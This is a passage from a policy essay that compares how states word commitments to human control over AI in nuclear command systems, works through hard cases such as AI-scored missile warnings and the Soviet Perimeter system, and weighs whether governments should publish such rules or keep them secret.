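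People have read more into the section than it contains. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop it, wrote in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early-warning capabilities. Congress referred more narrowly to strengthening the *security* of early-warning networks. That wording more naturally describes software that detects network intruders than software that judges whether an attack has begun, although the section does not forbid the second use. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) described the requirement for positive human action as a policy that Biden and Xi had agreed to in Lima. Their agreement was about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the statute concerns what happens after that decision.

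### China, Russia and the states outside the treaty

China published a white paper on arms control on 27 November 2025. In the passage on AI that the Arms Control Association quotes, China called it essential that humans bear "ultimate responsibility" and that people control "all relevant weapons systems". This sentence does not mention nuclear weapons, so it covers them only if they count as "relevant". A separate passage, in the NPT Briefing Book, describes a highly centralised nuclear command and units that strictly follow the orders of the Central Military Commission, but it does not discuss AI. China also wrote there that it is improving its early warning and its capacity for rapid response, two functions for which other states are considering AI.

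Russia made its first known statement of this kind in its national report to the 2026 conference. In the machine translation that the Arms Control Association uses, human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", and the country's top leaders exercise strict "oversight". The English text in Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter article, has strict "control" instead. Both are probably translations of the Russian word *kontrol*, which can have either meaning. The difference matters because "oversight" could describe leaders watching a system that runs by itself. Russia added that its approach remains constant as technology advances.

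India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". This could include decisions to move weapons or raise their readiness, as well as the decision to use them. In its response to a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, Pakistan noted that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and said that it supports this principle. This statement of support is slightly weaker than a promise about its own forces. But because Pakistan also endorsed the REAIM blueprint, its stated position extends to warning and execution, unlike India's.

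Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so a promise about who controls them would amount to an admission. North Korea's published law on its nuclear forces, from September 2022, gives Kim Jong Un sole command. If an attack endangers the command system, the law provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. It does not specify whether "automatically" refers to a machine or to officers with standing orders.

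### The formulas against the functions

The table compares these commitments with five functions of nuclear command. "Yes" means the wording requires some human role in that function, not that it rules out AI there. "Assumed" means the wording takes a human decision for granted.

| Commitment | Assessing a warning | Preparing options | Deciding | Sending and checking the order | Launching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
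| Britain's AI strategy, June 2022 | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| US, British and French working paper, July 2022 | If critical | If critical | Assumed | If critical | Yes |
| US posture review, October 2022 | If critical | If critical | Assumed | If critical | Yes |
| US–China affirmation, November 2024 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | No | No | Assumed | Yes, for checking | Yes |
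| China's white paper, November 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | Probably |
| Russia's national report, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| US national report, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Assumed | Yes | Yes |
| India's statement, February 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pakistan's own statement | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The states agree most about the decision itself and least about the two functions that come before it, where they are also most likely to use AI. A government could let software assess the sensor data, estimate the enemy's intentions and recommend a response, and still keep to the US–China statement as long as a person made the final decision. Including the word "informing" in that statement would extend it to at least some of the earlier work.

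Section 1638 applies only after the president has decided, but within that part of the chain it is the clearest about what the human must do. A "positive" action is something a person does, rather than something a person fails to prevent. The phrase excludes a human on the loop, since the weapon would then launch if the supervisor did nothing. The working paper's "control and involvement" could describe such a supervisor quite well.

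The Western formula also omits the act of deciding, covering only the actions that inform a decision and those that carry it out. The American versions fill this gap by naming the president. The working paper refers only to "sovereign decisions", without identifying who makes them.

### "Critical", "informing" and "human control"

The word "critical" limits the 2022 formula to some of the actions behind a nuclear decision, but the three governments did not explain how to identify them. An action could be critical because nobody could decide without it, because a mistake in it could lead to a wrongful launch, or because it takes place inside a system that the Pentagon certifies for nuclear command. A program that removes clutter from radar data before an officer sees it could be critical by the second test but not the first. If it let false tracks through, it could contribute to a mistaken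 launch, but if it stopped working, satellites would still provide a warning.

The American sentence of 2026 drops the words "critical" and "all" from the 2022 version, and could be read as either stricter or looser. Without "critical", it would literally require a human in the loop whenever anything informs the president, which would rule out even the automatic signal processing in early-warning radars. The administration is unlikely to have meant this, so the sentence must have an unstated limit. Without "all", an official could argue that one person somewhere between the satellite and the president is enough.

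"Informing" could refer only to the briefing the president receives, or to everything that feeds into it. Lin found it unclear whether official promises cover the assessment of warning data. The posture review contains some evidence that the American promise does. In the same paragraph as the promise, the U.S. Department of Defense describes safeguards against "misinformed" as well as accidental launches, and sensors that detect and characterise an attack. A reader would naturally take "informing" to include the data from those sensors. The review does not specify whether the term also includes ordinary intelligence, such as an AI summary of troop movements that reaches the president an hour before the first alarm.

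"Human control" is the broadest of the three terms. According to Su and colleagues, states have mostly debated it in talks on autonomous conventional weapons, where three ideas recur: someone is accountable, someone exercises judgement, and someone can intervene. A system can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. China's phrase about "ultimate responsibility" is closest to accountability, but a leader can be responsible for the output of a machine he does not understand. Russia's phrase emphasises judgement. An operator with an off switch can intervene but may have no basis for judging when to use it.

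Even "in the loop" leaves room for interpretation. The Arms Control Association takes its definition from a 2012 Pentagon text, under which a human operator must select specific targets and authorise their engagement. This fits a weapon that fires at targets but not a model that estimates whether a radar track is a missile, because the model does not engage anything. Someone would have to decide whether the human must approve each estimate, see the underlying data, or just be present when the estimate goes up the chain of command.

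### Four hard cases

#### AI scores a missile warning

Suppose a model combines satellite and radar data to estimate the probability that an attack is under way. Saltini expects governments to see value in a system like this, since AI could help vet possible launches faster before anyone informs the leaders. In one version, an officer compares the estimate with the raw data and decides whether to pass it on. In another, any estimate above a threshold goes straight to the president's advisers.

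All the formulas permit the version with the officer. The US–China affirmation, the Indian statement and Pakistan's own statement also permit the version without one, because a human would still make the final decision. The blueprint that Pakistan's statement endorsed may not permit it. Britain's AI strategy does not address the question. Section 1638 does not address it directly either, though someone could argue that confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor is a nuclear safeguard, and that a single merged score would compromise it.

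Under the working paper and the posture review, the version without an officer breaks the American promise only if the score is critical, in which case a critical step goes ahead without human approval. A government could reply that the score is only one input among several, so nothing critical depends on it. That would be hard to accept if the score shaped the whole conference, as a figure of 97% probably would. The US sentence of 2026 seems to forbid the version without an officer whether or not the score is critical. Russia's report might forbid it too, if human judgement has to be decisive throughout "the field of nuclear weapons". China's sentence would apply only if a warning system counts as a relevant weapons system.

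Governments may be tempted to drop an officer's check because it takes time, and the temptation would be greatest when a missile from a nearby submarine left only minutes to respond. But the Pentagon wrote in the posture review that the president would have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios, which is some reason to keep the check.

#### AI drafts the leader's options

If a language model searches the library of prepared strike plans, picks three that suit the crisis and writes a page on each, the president still chooses among them. Every rule that covers only the decision therefore permits this use. Section 1638 comes close to encouraging it, since Congress welcomed AI that makes planning more efficient.

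The Western formula of 2022 would require a human role in drafting the list if that step is critical to informing the president, as it surely is when the president sees only the list. A planner who reads and approves the three pages would satisfy "in the loop". But the planner may not know what the model left out, and none of the published formulas deals with omissions. If the library also held a non-nuclear option, or a plan that would kill far fewer people, its absence would affect the decision more than any error on the page.

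Another American rule might constrain the model more than the promise to keep a human in the loop. According to the posture review, the secretary of defense reviews and approves all nuclear plans, and lawyers take part in preparing them. A model that only selected from approved plans would comply with this rule, but one that combined parts of two plans during a crisis would produce a new plan that neither the secretary nor the lawyers had seen. The question may become more pressing, because software that sorts options would be more useful with a longer list of them, and the Arms Control Association (2026) reports that the Pentagon is planning new guidance with more emphasis on limited nuclear options.

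#### AI reroutes an order through damaged networks

After a first strike, software detects that a ground station no longer responds and sends the president's order through a satellite and an aircraft instead. The software does not alter the message, and the crew checks the codes as usual.

The American posture review sets the strictest rule for routing. Delivering the order is part of executing the decision, and if only one route is left, choosing it is plainly critical, so a human in the loop would have to approve the change. Waiting for that approval could delay a valid order at the worst moment, which gives American officials a strong reason to treat routing as a technical matter that is not critical. The working paper is easier to satisfy, since an operator who watches the network and can overrule the software arguably provides "control and involvement". The United States has made both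 promises, although the first suggests a human in the loop for rerouting and the second allows a human on the loop.

Section 1638 permits software to reroute an order as long as the crew can still validate the message and the order cannot be carried out without the crew's action. The US–China, Indian and Pakistani statements do not cover the transmission of orders. China's description of its nuclear command requires units to follow orders accurately, which faithful rerouting would help them do. Britain's promise of political control is also consistent with rerouting if the software only delivers what the prime minister ordered.

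A harder case arises if the software gives launch orders priority over all other traffic and an order recalling the bombers waits in the queue. The American formulas of 2022 and 2026 both cover decisions to end nuclear use, so the recall has the same protection as the launch. The other formulas do not mention ending nuclear use, although the working paper's phrase about decisions on employment is broad enough to include it.

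#### Authority passes to surviving officers

Finally, suppose a system monitors communications with the capital and seismic and radiation sensors. If it concludes that a nuclear attack has killed the leaders, it gives a few officers in a bunker the launch codes and the authority to use them, and the officers decide whether to launch. The Soviet Perimeter system worked similarly.

The US–China affirmation and the Indian and Pakistani statements permit a machine to transfer launch authority to officers, because humans still control the decision to use the weapons. The working paper would probably forbid an entirely automatic transfer, since giving officers the power to launch is about as critical as an action can be. The American formulas are hard to apply because they protect decisions "by the President", and if the officers decide for themselves, there is no presidential decision to inform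 or execute. American law instead provides a line of successors who would become or act as president.

Official texts on who may order nuclear use are more relevant than the texts on AI. The NPT Briefing Book reprints several of them. Britain reserves the decision for the prime minister and France for the president. Russia's 2024 doctrine gives it to the president and calls for centralised command. Read strictly, these texts forbid officers to decide on their own. But they seem to be written for cases where the leader is alive. Russia promises in the same doctrine that it can inflict unacceptable damage "under any circumstances", and a government that takes this seriously needs some arrangement in case its president dies. The British letters to submarine captains solve part of the problem by recording the prime minister's wishes in advance, although a letter may leave the choice to the captain.

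India comes closest to admitting that it has an arrangement for transferring launch authority. In 2003 its government said it had approved alternate chains of command for retaliation "in all eventualities", but did not describe them. North Korea's law goes further by providing for the strike itself. If a machine carried out that strike, it would violate every formula in the table, but North Korea has not endorsed any of them. The other governments could state that no automatic system will transfer launch authority, but this might encourage a rival to target the leadership.

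### Whether the vagueness is a fault

The Arms Control Association's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations*, from August 2026, criticises the nuclear powers for endorsing a human in the loop without agreeing on how to apply or enforce it. The hard cases support this criticism. A government can satisfy several of the formulas while software does everything except make the final decision, and it can avoid others by calling a step non-critical. Vague promises may also do harm if legislators or rival governments mistake them for real limits and stop asking questions.

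The best defense of this wording is that rivals could not have agreed on anything more precise. A definition that listed functions would press each government to reveal whether it automates them. Governments also mean different things by NC3, and the United States and China had hardly any experience of discussing nuclear risk. The U.S. Department of Defense wrote in 2022 that it had made little progress with China despite consistent efforts. Given these obstacles, a short sentence about the decision was an achievement, because it put the point on record at the highest level and gave later negotiators something to build on.

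Russia's behaviour fits this reply. In comments to the United Nations in December 2024, it accepted human control as an important constraint on military AI but opposed putting "meaningful human control" and similar terms into international agreements, because they lack a clear legal definition. Russia would probably have rejected a detailed text that relied on those terms at the outset. In autumn 2025 it joined other nuclear powers in opposing a UN resolution on the subject, but in 2026 it published a general sentence of its own. Strategic Simplicity describes this as a possible opening, since the Non-Aligned Movement and Brazil, among others, had asked for commitments on AI and nuclear decisions.

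States have made general nuclear promises more precise before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of planned missile launches that would go beyond their own territory in the other's direction. In 1988 they extended this to all launches of long-range ballistic missiles and required at least 24 hours' notice, stating the launch and impact areas. Negotiators on AI would have some existing work to start from. The five NPT nuclear powers, led by China, have compiled two editions of a glossary of nuclear terms, which could in principle include "human control". The Arms Control Association has proposed negotiating a binding declaration on human control, accompanied by best practices for operations.

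There is little sign of this so far. The Arms Control Association found in 2026 that the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put the principle into practice. American wording has become less specific since 2022. The United States made its formula an explicit prohibition in a 2024 list of banned AI uses, but has since withdrawn the list. The missile-launch rules took 17 years to become precise, and AI is changing much faster than missiles did.

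The need for agreement between rivals also explains only some of the vagueness. It accounts for the US–China sentence, which is narrow though fairly clear about what it covers, but not for "critical" or "informing", which the United States first used in a paper with two allies and then in a document of its own. The United States could define both words without asking China or Russia. For example, it could state that "informing" includes assessing sensor data, and that an officer must approve any machine assessment before it reaches the president. This would identify a function and a human role without naming a system, a threshold or a site. Officials may have avoided such a definition to keep their options open, or because the services and agencies involved do not agree on one.

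## The arguments for publishing and for secrecy

People who want governments to publish definitions of this kind, or more detailed rules, expect publication to calm rivals, strengthen deterrence, hold officials to their word and persuade other states to follow. People who favour secrecy worry that publication would help an attacker, remove useful ambiguity, bind a government to a rule in a crisis and expose other secrets. Most of these arguments are strong for some parts of a rule and weak for others.

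### Calming a rival

A government that fears an accidental or automated launch by its rival may keep its own missiles ready to fire within minutes, or let more officers order a launch. Either step makes accidental war more likely. If the rival publishes a rule that reduces this fear, the rival becomes safer too.

The argument holds only if rivals have such fears. Shanahan thinks the mere perception that a state is bringing AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising, and Cold War evidence makes this plausible. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, recorded interviews with former Soviet officers and weapons designers. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published and summarised the study in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Nearly all the Soviet interviewees had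 believed that the United States was preparing a first strike. One reason was that satellite photographs showed American missile silos close together and poorly protected, so the Soviet high command concluded that the missiles were meant for striking first. American analysts, meanwhile, had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness.

A published rule also has to be believed, and past assurances about nuclear use have met with disbelief. In 1993 the missile specialist Viktor Surikov told Hines that an American who denied that the United States planned to strike first in a crisis was either ignorant or lying. The Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reports that this promise met considerable scepticism, although he thinks the Soviet Union had neither the capability nor a plan for a first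 strike on American strategic forces. The scepticism may have been justified, because Surikov described pre-emption as the basic Soviet posture too.

A description of procedure might be more convincing than a promise about intentions, because foreign analysts can compare it with exercises and equipment. For example, according to Podvig, Soviet launch systems could not physically carry out a launch order in peacetime. The leaders first had to send a "preliminary command" that connected the channels for such an order. The General Staff then normally waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before the leaders decided whether to retaliate. Americans who knew this would have had less reason to fear that a false alarm in Moscow would start a war. The Soviet Union never tried to explain the procedure to the United States, and Podvig doubts that the explanation would have worked.

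### Perimeter, the deterrent that nobody announced

Deterrence depends on what the adversary believes. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, cites Henry Kissinger's formula, in which deterrence is the product of capability, will and the opponent's belief in both, so without that belief there is no deterrence. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy all life if anyone attacks, but does not announce it in time to prevent an attack.

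The Soviet Union did build something a little like it, called Perimeter. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a *New York Times* article, gave an early public account based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. In a crisis, the General Staff would send a radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the codes that unlocked the missiles. The station could then order a launch without headquarters. Its equipment monitored for a break in communications with the General Staff and for nuclear explosions nearby. If it detected both, it would compose a launch order and send it to sites up to 600 miles away, where rockets carrying radio transmitters would take off. For about 30 minutes, they would fly over the missile fields and broadcast signals that fired the missiles below without any action by local crews.

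Blair wrote that a small team at the station carried out certain mechanical steps and that the rest was automated. He also described a test on 13 November 1984 in which one of the rockets relayed an order to a long-range missile, and the missile left its silo and flew towards Kamchatka.

The dispute is mainly about whether the Soviet Union deployed an automatic trigger. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his subordinates had designed one with seismic, light and radiation sensors, and that two senior officials had approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of another general, and according to Surikov it "was never realized". General Andrian Danilevich also said that the Soviet Union had explored such systems and stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. But Burr and Savranskaya note that several other interviewees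 said the automatic trigger was deployed, to be switched on only in a crisis.

Podvig concludes from Soviet documents that the system never operated in an automatic mode, so someone in the chain of command still had to assess the situation. He says the leaders' preliminary command authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if it confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's main post. His documents are probably better evidence than what retired officials remembered in the early 1990s, but he says outsiders still do not know how much freedom the officers at that post had beyond passing the order on.

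Keeping Perimeter secret is puzzling because the system could deter an attack on the Soviet leadership only if the enemy knew that retaliation would follow anyway. Some Soviet planners saw this. Podvig describes a 1980s proposal to switch on the automatic mode in a period of danger and notify the adversary, but the leadership did not support it.

The Soviet Union may have kept Perimeter secret for several reasons. Disclosure would have drawn American attention to the system's radio stations and rockets, which an attacker could then try to jam or destroy. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces, gave the journalist Nicholas Thompson a different reason in 2009, saying that Perimeter was partly meant to restrain Soviet leaders, who could wait out a doubtful warning if they were sure they could retaliate later. A system with that purpose would work just as well in secret.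 The simplest explanation may be that the Soviet Union did not explain any of its nuclear command procedures to the United States.

The secrecy left outsiders to guess. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when Thompson told James Woolsey about the system, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Woolsey had been director of the CIA when Blair's article appeared. RAND, an American research organisation, later listed a false indication of attack in "Dead Hand" as one of three routes to an inadvertent nuclear war, and described the system as allowing a launch without the national leadership's oversight. If Podvig is right, Moscow could have told Washington that it could still retaliate after losing its leaders, and that officers would still make the decision. This would have supported deterrence and been less frightening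 than what Americans came to imagine.

### Rules that citizens can read

Officials sometimes adopt nuclear procedures that voters and legislators would question if they knew about them. One example is launch-on-warning, the practice of firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. National Security Archive (2019), a collection of declassified records, documents frequent and intensive criticism of the practice because of the risk of accidental launch. Launch-on-warning has been part of American nuclear strategy since the late 1970s, but the public has rarely heard the high-level debate about it. Some of the documents came out only after researchers requested them.

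The same records weaken the argument somewhat. Critics inside the government knew the rule and objected to it, but successive administrations still kept the option of prompt launch. Publication would have added outside critics, who might have changed nothing, but without publication outsiders could hardly begin to object. When Blair called in 1993 for the president to revoke any advance authority commanders had to launch nuclear weapons, he could only presume that such authority still existed.

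Defenders of secrecy can reply that voters cannot judge a radar threshold and that legislators with security clearances can check it for them. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the threshold, but a much weaker one for withholding who decides or which tasks a machine may do, since ordinary citizens can have a sensible opinion about both.

Some numbers are also useful to the public. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on a website about Russian nuclear forces, includes yearly counts of the conferences that American officers held to evaluate possible attacks. Outsiders can use such counts to see whether alarms are becoming more common, without learning how to cause one.

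### Whether other states follow

A state that publishes a rule may also hope that others will adopt it. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop, and two former American officials explained some of the history in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 interview. Chris McGuire, who had worked for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, suggested in mid-2021 that the White House rule out AI for decisions on nuclear use. He recalled that Pentagon officials found the idea strange, and that the promise got into the posture review almost because they had more important things to argue about. Pranay Vaddi, who later handled arms control at the National Security Council, said that Britain and France adopted versions later in 2022, and that the United States then spent a couple of years seeking a similar statement from China.

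Britain's AI strategy and the three governments' working paper both came out months before the posture review, so the public dates do not quite fit this order of events. The allies cannot have been responding to the published review, and probably coordinated with Washington in private. China's statement is better evidence that an existing American promise can help to bring about one from another country. But it took a long diplomatic effort, and China accepted only the sentence about the decision itself, since a rival can choose to match only the part of a rule that restricts it least.

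The coded locks on nuclear weapons may be an earlier example of a state revealing a safeguard without weakening it. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks, called permissive action links, for American weapons in NATO. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed American safeguards of this kind at a public arms control conference in Michigan. The codes and the design of the locks remained secret. People who follow nuclear weapons have known for decades that the locks exist, and the locks still work.

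It does not show that the disclosure changed Soviet behaviour. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union introduced similar blocking devices only much later, and it had its own reasons to want central control. The disclosure also left room for a serious misunderstanding at home. Blair wrote in 1993 that the American and Russian militaries each held all the codes needed to order an all-out attack, although people widely believed that neither could launch without codes from its president. People had heard about the locks but did not know who held the codes. A promise that a human must approve a machine's output could mislead in the same way.

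### Details that help an attacker

The strongest argument for secrecy is that an adversary could use the details of a rule to deceive or disable the system. States do look for such weaknesses. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes an alleged American programme of the early 1980s, CANOPY WING, which was meant to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those for strategic nuclear forces. The United States kept the programme secret because the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily.

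An AI system would add vulnerabilities of its own, which disclosure could expose. An attacker who knew that any warning score above 90% went directly to the president's advisers would know what score his false data had to produce. He could also target the sensor the model weighted most heavily if he knew which one it was. But publishing a rule that an officer must compare every score with the raw readings would give him little help and might deter him, because he would have to fool the officer as well.

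Advocates of openness could object that capable adversaries already know many of the details. The account of CANOPY WING, for example, comes from East German intelligence sources, so at least one adversary knew about the programme. But leaks can do harm. Green and Long recount that the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s until a spy ring revealed this to Moscow, and that it took years to recover some of that ability. The possibility of a leak is a reason to design systems that can survive one, but it does little to justify publishing the secret.

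*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) examines when states deliberately reveal military secrets. Revealing a capability can impress an adversary, but some capabilities work only while the adversary does not understand them. Green and Long argue that revealing even these can be worthwhile in a long peacetime rivalry, although most earlier scholars thought states had little incentive to do so. They argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it has a substitute, and if the adversary will struggle to develop a countermeasure. They find support for this in a detailed study of Cold War submarine hunting.

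Their earlier essay gives the example of a Korean airliner that a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983. The Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the incident, which revealed that American intelligence could listen to Soviet air defence communications. But the method was hardly unique, and changing the communications would have been expensive for a Soviet air defence force that disliked reform.

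The theory needs some adjustment for rules about AI, because Green and Long are concerned with capabilities that a state reveals to impress an opponent, while a rule on human control is meant to calm one. It hardly matters whether such a rule is unique. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate the risk that revealed military technology will spread, but the spread of a safeguard to other states would be a benefit. What an adversary can do with the information still matters a great deal. An adversary can't counter a human check just by knowing that an officer reviews every warning, but it may be able to if it knows what is on the officer's checklist.

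Holmes adds that a state can show what a weapon does while hiding the technical data. Green and Long describe a less honest version, in which the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false information about how. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* also includes disclosures that lead a competitor to waste money on defences against something it only partly understands. These methods may help deterrence, but they make reassurance harder, because a government that knows its rival uses disclosure to deceive will also question that rival's reassurances.

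Secrecy also has military drawbacks. The United States limits knowledge of its most sensitive programmes to small groups, and Green and Long report that even participants in classified war games may have to take a secret capability on trust. One wargamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". Officers who cannot read a rule on AI in nuclear warning may break it without noticing, for example by passing on an AI summary from a system outside NC3. However, a government can give these officers access to the rule without publishing it.

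### Kerckhoffs's principle

A well-known argument against relying on secrecy comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist working in France, wrote that a military cipher should not depend on a secret design, and that it should cause no trouble if the design fell into enemy hands. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can easily change, has to stay secret. Modern encryption follows this principle. The standard methods are public, and experts have searched them for faults for years, which is a good reason to trust them.

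Parts of NC3 fit the principle well. Crews check a launch order against sealed codes, and a sound method of authentication, like a sound lock on a weapon, should remain secure if an enemy learns how it works but not what the codes are. If publishing the general method would let someone forge an order, the method is insecure, and the government should replace it whether or not it publishes anything.

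Much of NC3 has no key to change, however. If an enemy learns where an aircraft flies to relay orders, or how long a crew waits before trying another route, the government may need months or years to change those arrangements. A cipher also keeps a message from being read or forged, but it doesn't stop an enemy from blowing up the transmitter. Keeping locations and fallback routes secret provides some protection against physical attack, which is the protection a network needs most if it has to deliver an order during a nuclear attack.

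Someone who has a machine learning model's parameters can search for inputs that make it give the wrong answer, and its owners can't fix this by changing a password. They may have to retrain and retest the model. Outside experts could help find such weaknesses, as they do with ciphers, but an NC3 model can't get the same scrutiny because few experts hold the necessary clearances and nobody can test the model in a real nuclear war. A fault that outsiders found might also remain in the deployed model for a long time.

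Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore useful for testing a rule's design, but it is a poor guide to whether the rule should be published. It gives officials a reason to ask which safeguards would fail if a spy copied the rule. They should strengthen those safeguards first and keep them secret until they have done so.

### Keeping an enemy unsure

Some governments regard ambiguity itself as a deterrent, because an enemy who does not know how a state would respond has to allow for the worst. Podvig suggests that Russia's recent public references to launching on warning may serve this purpose. They do not necessarily mean that Russia prefers to launch on warning.

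Uncertainty about what a leader would choose makes attacking riskier, but uncertainty about whether a machine might launch without the leader also makes it riskier not to attack. Deterrence depends on states believing that they will be safe if they hold back. A rival that thinks a computer may fire at it anyway has less reason to hold back, and in a bad crisis might try to destroy the computer first. A government can therefore keep its intentions vague while making clear that a person will decide.

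The difficult case is a state with a weak or highly centralised command, which may fear that promising human control will encourage an enemy to kill the humans. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the United States has little need to automate its chain of command because it trusts its forces to carry out an order and has planned extensively for an attack on its leaders. He thought that Russia trusted its people less and might see more value in an automatic system. On this view, the argument for ambiguity is stronger for Russia or North Korea than for the United States. Even these states could announce that surviving officers have the authority to retaliate, which would deter an attack on the leader without an automatic system, though a leader who fears his own generals may dislike the idea.

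### Changing a rule in a crisis

A published rule can be hard to abandon when circumstances change. A government may promise that an officer will approve every machine assessment, then find during a war that its officers are dead or that missiles are arriving too quickly for an officer to review each assessment. If it drops the promise openly, its rival may think it is preparing to launch, but dropping it in secret would make the published rule false.

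McGuire reports that the Pentagon was uncomfortable with any red line beyond the decision to use nuclear weapons, because more automation may bring military advantages. He insists that a human must make the first decision, but expects that after the first nuclear exchange commanders would delegate many decisions and AI might make some of them. The published American statements do not limit the requirement for a human decision to first use.

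One answer is to write the exceptions into the rule. STRATCOM did this in its two-action rule for missile reports, which a commander may relax in a crisis. But such an exception may alarm a rival more than silence, since it weakens the safeguard just when the rival is most worried. The Soviet proposal to announce an automatic mode in a period of danger would have had the same problem. Americans would have first heard of the system during a confrontation, with no way to tell a warning from a bluff.

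Public rules are hard to change, which also makes them valuable, because a rival gets little reassurance from a promise that a leader can abandon without consequences. Governments should therefore publish only rules they would be willing to keep in the worst case they plan for. This favours publishing a short rule about who makes the first decision, which McGuire thinks has little downside, over a long list of procedures that commanders would need to adapt under attack.

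### One disclosure and the next

Officials can also appeal to the mosaic theory and argue that a harmless fact will expose a harmful one. The release of the Soviet radio intercepts in 1983 is an example, since publishing the pilots' words also revealed that someone had been listening. A list of tasks forbidden to AI could have a similar effect. If it covered only the handling of launch orders, a careful reader might guess from the omission that AI already helped choose targets.

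This reasoning can justify almost any amount of secrecy, because nearly every fact is connected to some other fact. Burr and Savranskaya describe an extreme case from the 2000s, when an appeals panel released more of an official history of the first unified American nuclear war plan. The plan had 1,043 aim points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. The other 337 were in China, Eastern Europe and other communist countries, but the panel withheld the number for each. It is hard to see how an adversary could use those numbers more than forty years later.

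Officials have classified material that was previously unclassified. The National Security Archive's catalogue lists Hines's *Interview with Colonel General Varfolomei Vladimirovich Korobushin* (1992) as unclassified, with portions "retroactively" classified. According to Surikov, Korobushin's advice ended the automatic trigger for Perimeter.

Under a stricter version of the argument, the official would have to describe how someone could infer the secret fact from the published one. The official could do this for the list of forbidden tasks, because a reader might notice a gap in it, but probably not for the aim points from the 1960s. The government might fix the problem with the list by adding a general phrase to cover unnamed tasks, although this would bring back some of the vagueness that the list was supposed to remove.

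### A calculation

A simple inequality brings several of these arguments together. Publish a part of a rule if

*p* × *B* > *q* × *D*

Here *p* is the chance that the rival believes the statement, *B* is the benefit of reassuring it, *q* is the chance that an adversary learns something new and useful from publication, and *D* is the damage if it does. The table applies this to three parts of the invented ban on AI in launch orders. All the numbers are illustrative, and *B* and *D* are in the same arbitrary units.

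| Part of the rule | *p* | *B* | *p* × *B* | *q* | *D* | *q* × *D* | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principle: no AI may originate or transmit a launch order | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 | Publish |
| List of covered functions, without system names | 0.4 | 30 | 12 | 0.2 | 25 | 5 | Publish |
| Threshold: a third officer steps in after 40 seconds | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 60 | 42 | Withhold |

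The list does best here because a rival learns more from it than from the principle, and may find it slightly easier to believe since it commits the government to something specific. An American official applying the damage test would look only at the right-hand side, and so might classify the list because of the 5 without weighing the 12.

The result for the principle holds even if the rival is very sceptical, since *p* would have to fall below 0.01 to reverse it. It is more sensitive to the kind of damage assumed. If the main danger is that an enemy concludes that killing the crews would stop the order, *q* might be 0.3 and *D* 25. The right side is then 7.5 and the left side 6, so the government should keep the principle secret.

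The decision about the list changes if *p* falls below about 0.17, *D* rises above 60, or *q* rises above 0.48. Gaps in the list could raise *q* that far if they showed where the government uses AI, so much depends on how well officials word the list.

Publishing the 40-second limit would not be justified even with *p* at 1, because the benefit would be only 5. If the adversary already knows the limit and *q* is 0.02, the expected damage is 1.2, which is less than the benefit of 1.5, but the government would do better to change the limit than to publish it. Publishing a different threshold, such as the minimum number of tests for the message software, could also be justified. *D* might then be 2, and the expected damage would be 1.4 even with *q* at 0.7.

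The inequality leaves out some important effects. Citizens and legislators benefit from a readable rule whether or not a foreign government believes it. If this benefit were worth 6, it would justify publishing the list even with *p* at zero. But a rival who disbelieves a statement may become more suspicious. If disbelief did 12 units of harm, the expected harm from publishing the list would be 0.6 × 12, or 7.2, slightly more than the net gain of 7 in the table.

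It also treats each part of a rule separately, which is a mistake when an adversary can combine them. Suppose publishing the suppliers' names has an expected benefit of 3 and expected damage of 2. The names and the list of functions would each pass alone. Together they would have a benefit of 15, but if an adversary could use them to work out which company to infiltrate, *q* might be 0.5 and *D* 60, for expected damage of 30. The government should publish the list and keep the names secret, and it needs to decide this before releasing either, because it cannot take the names back once they are out.

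## Whether others can believe a rule about a secret system

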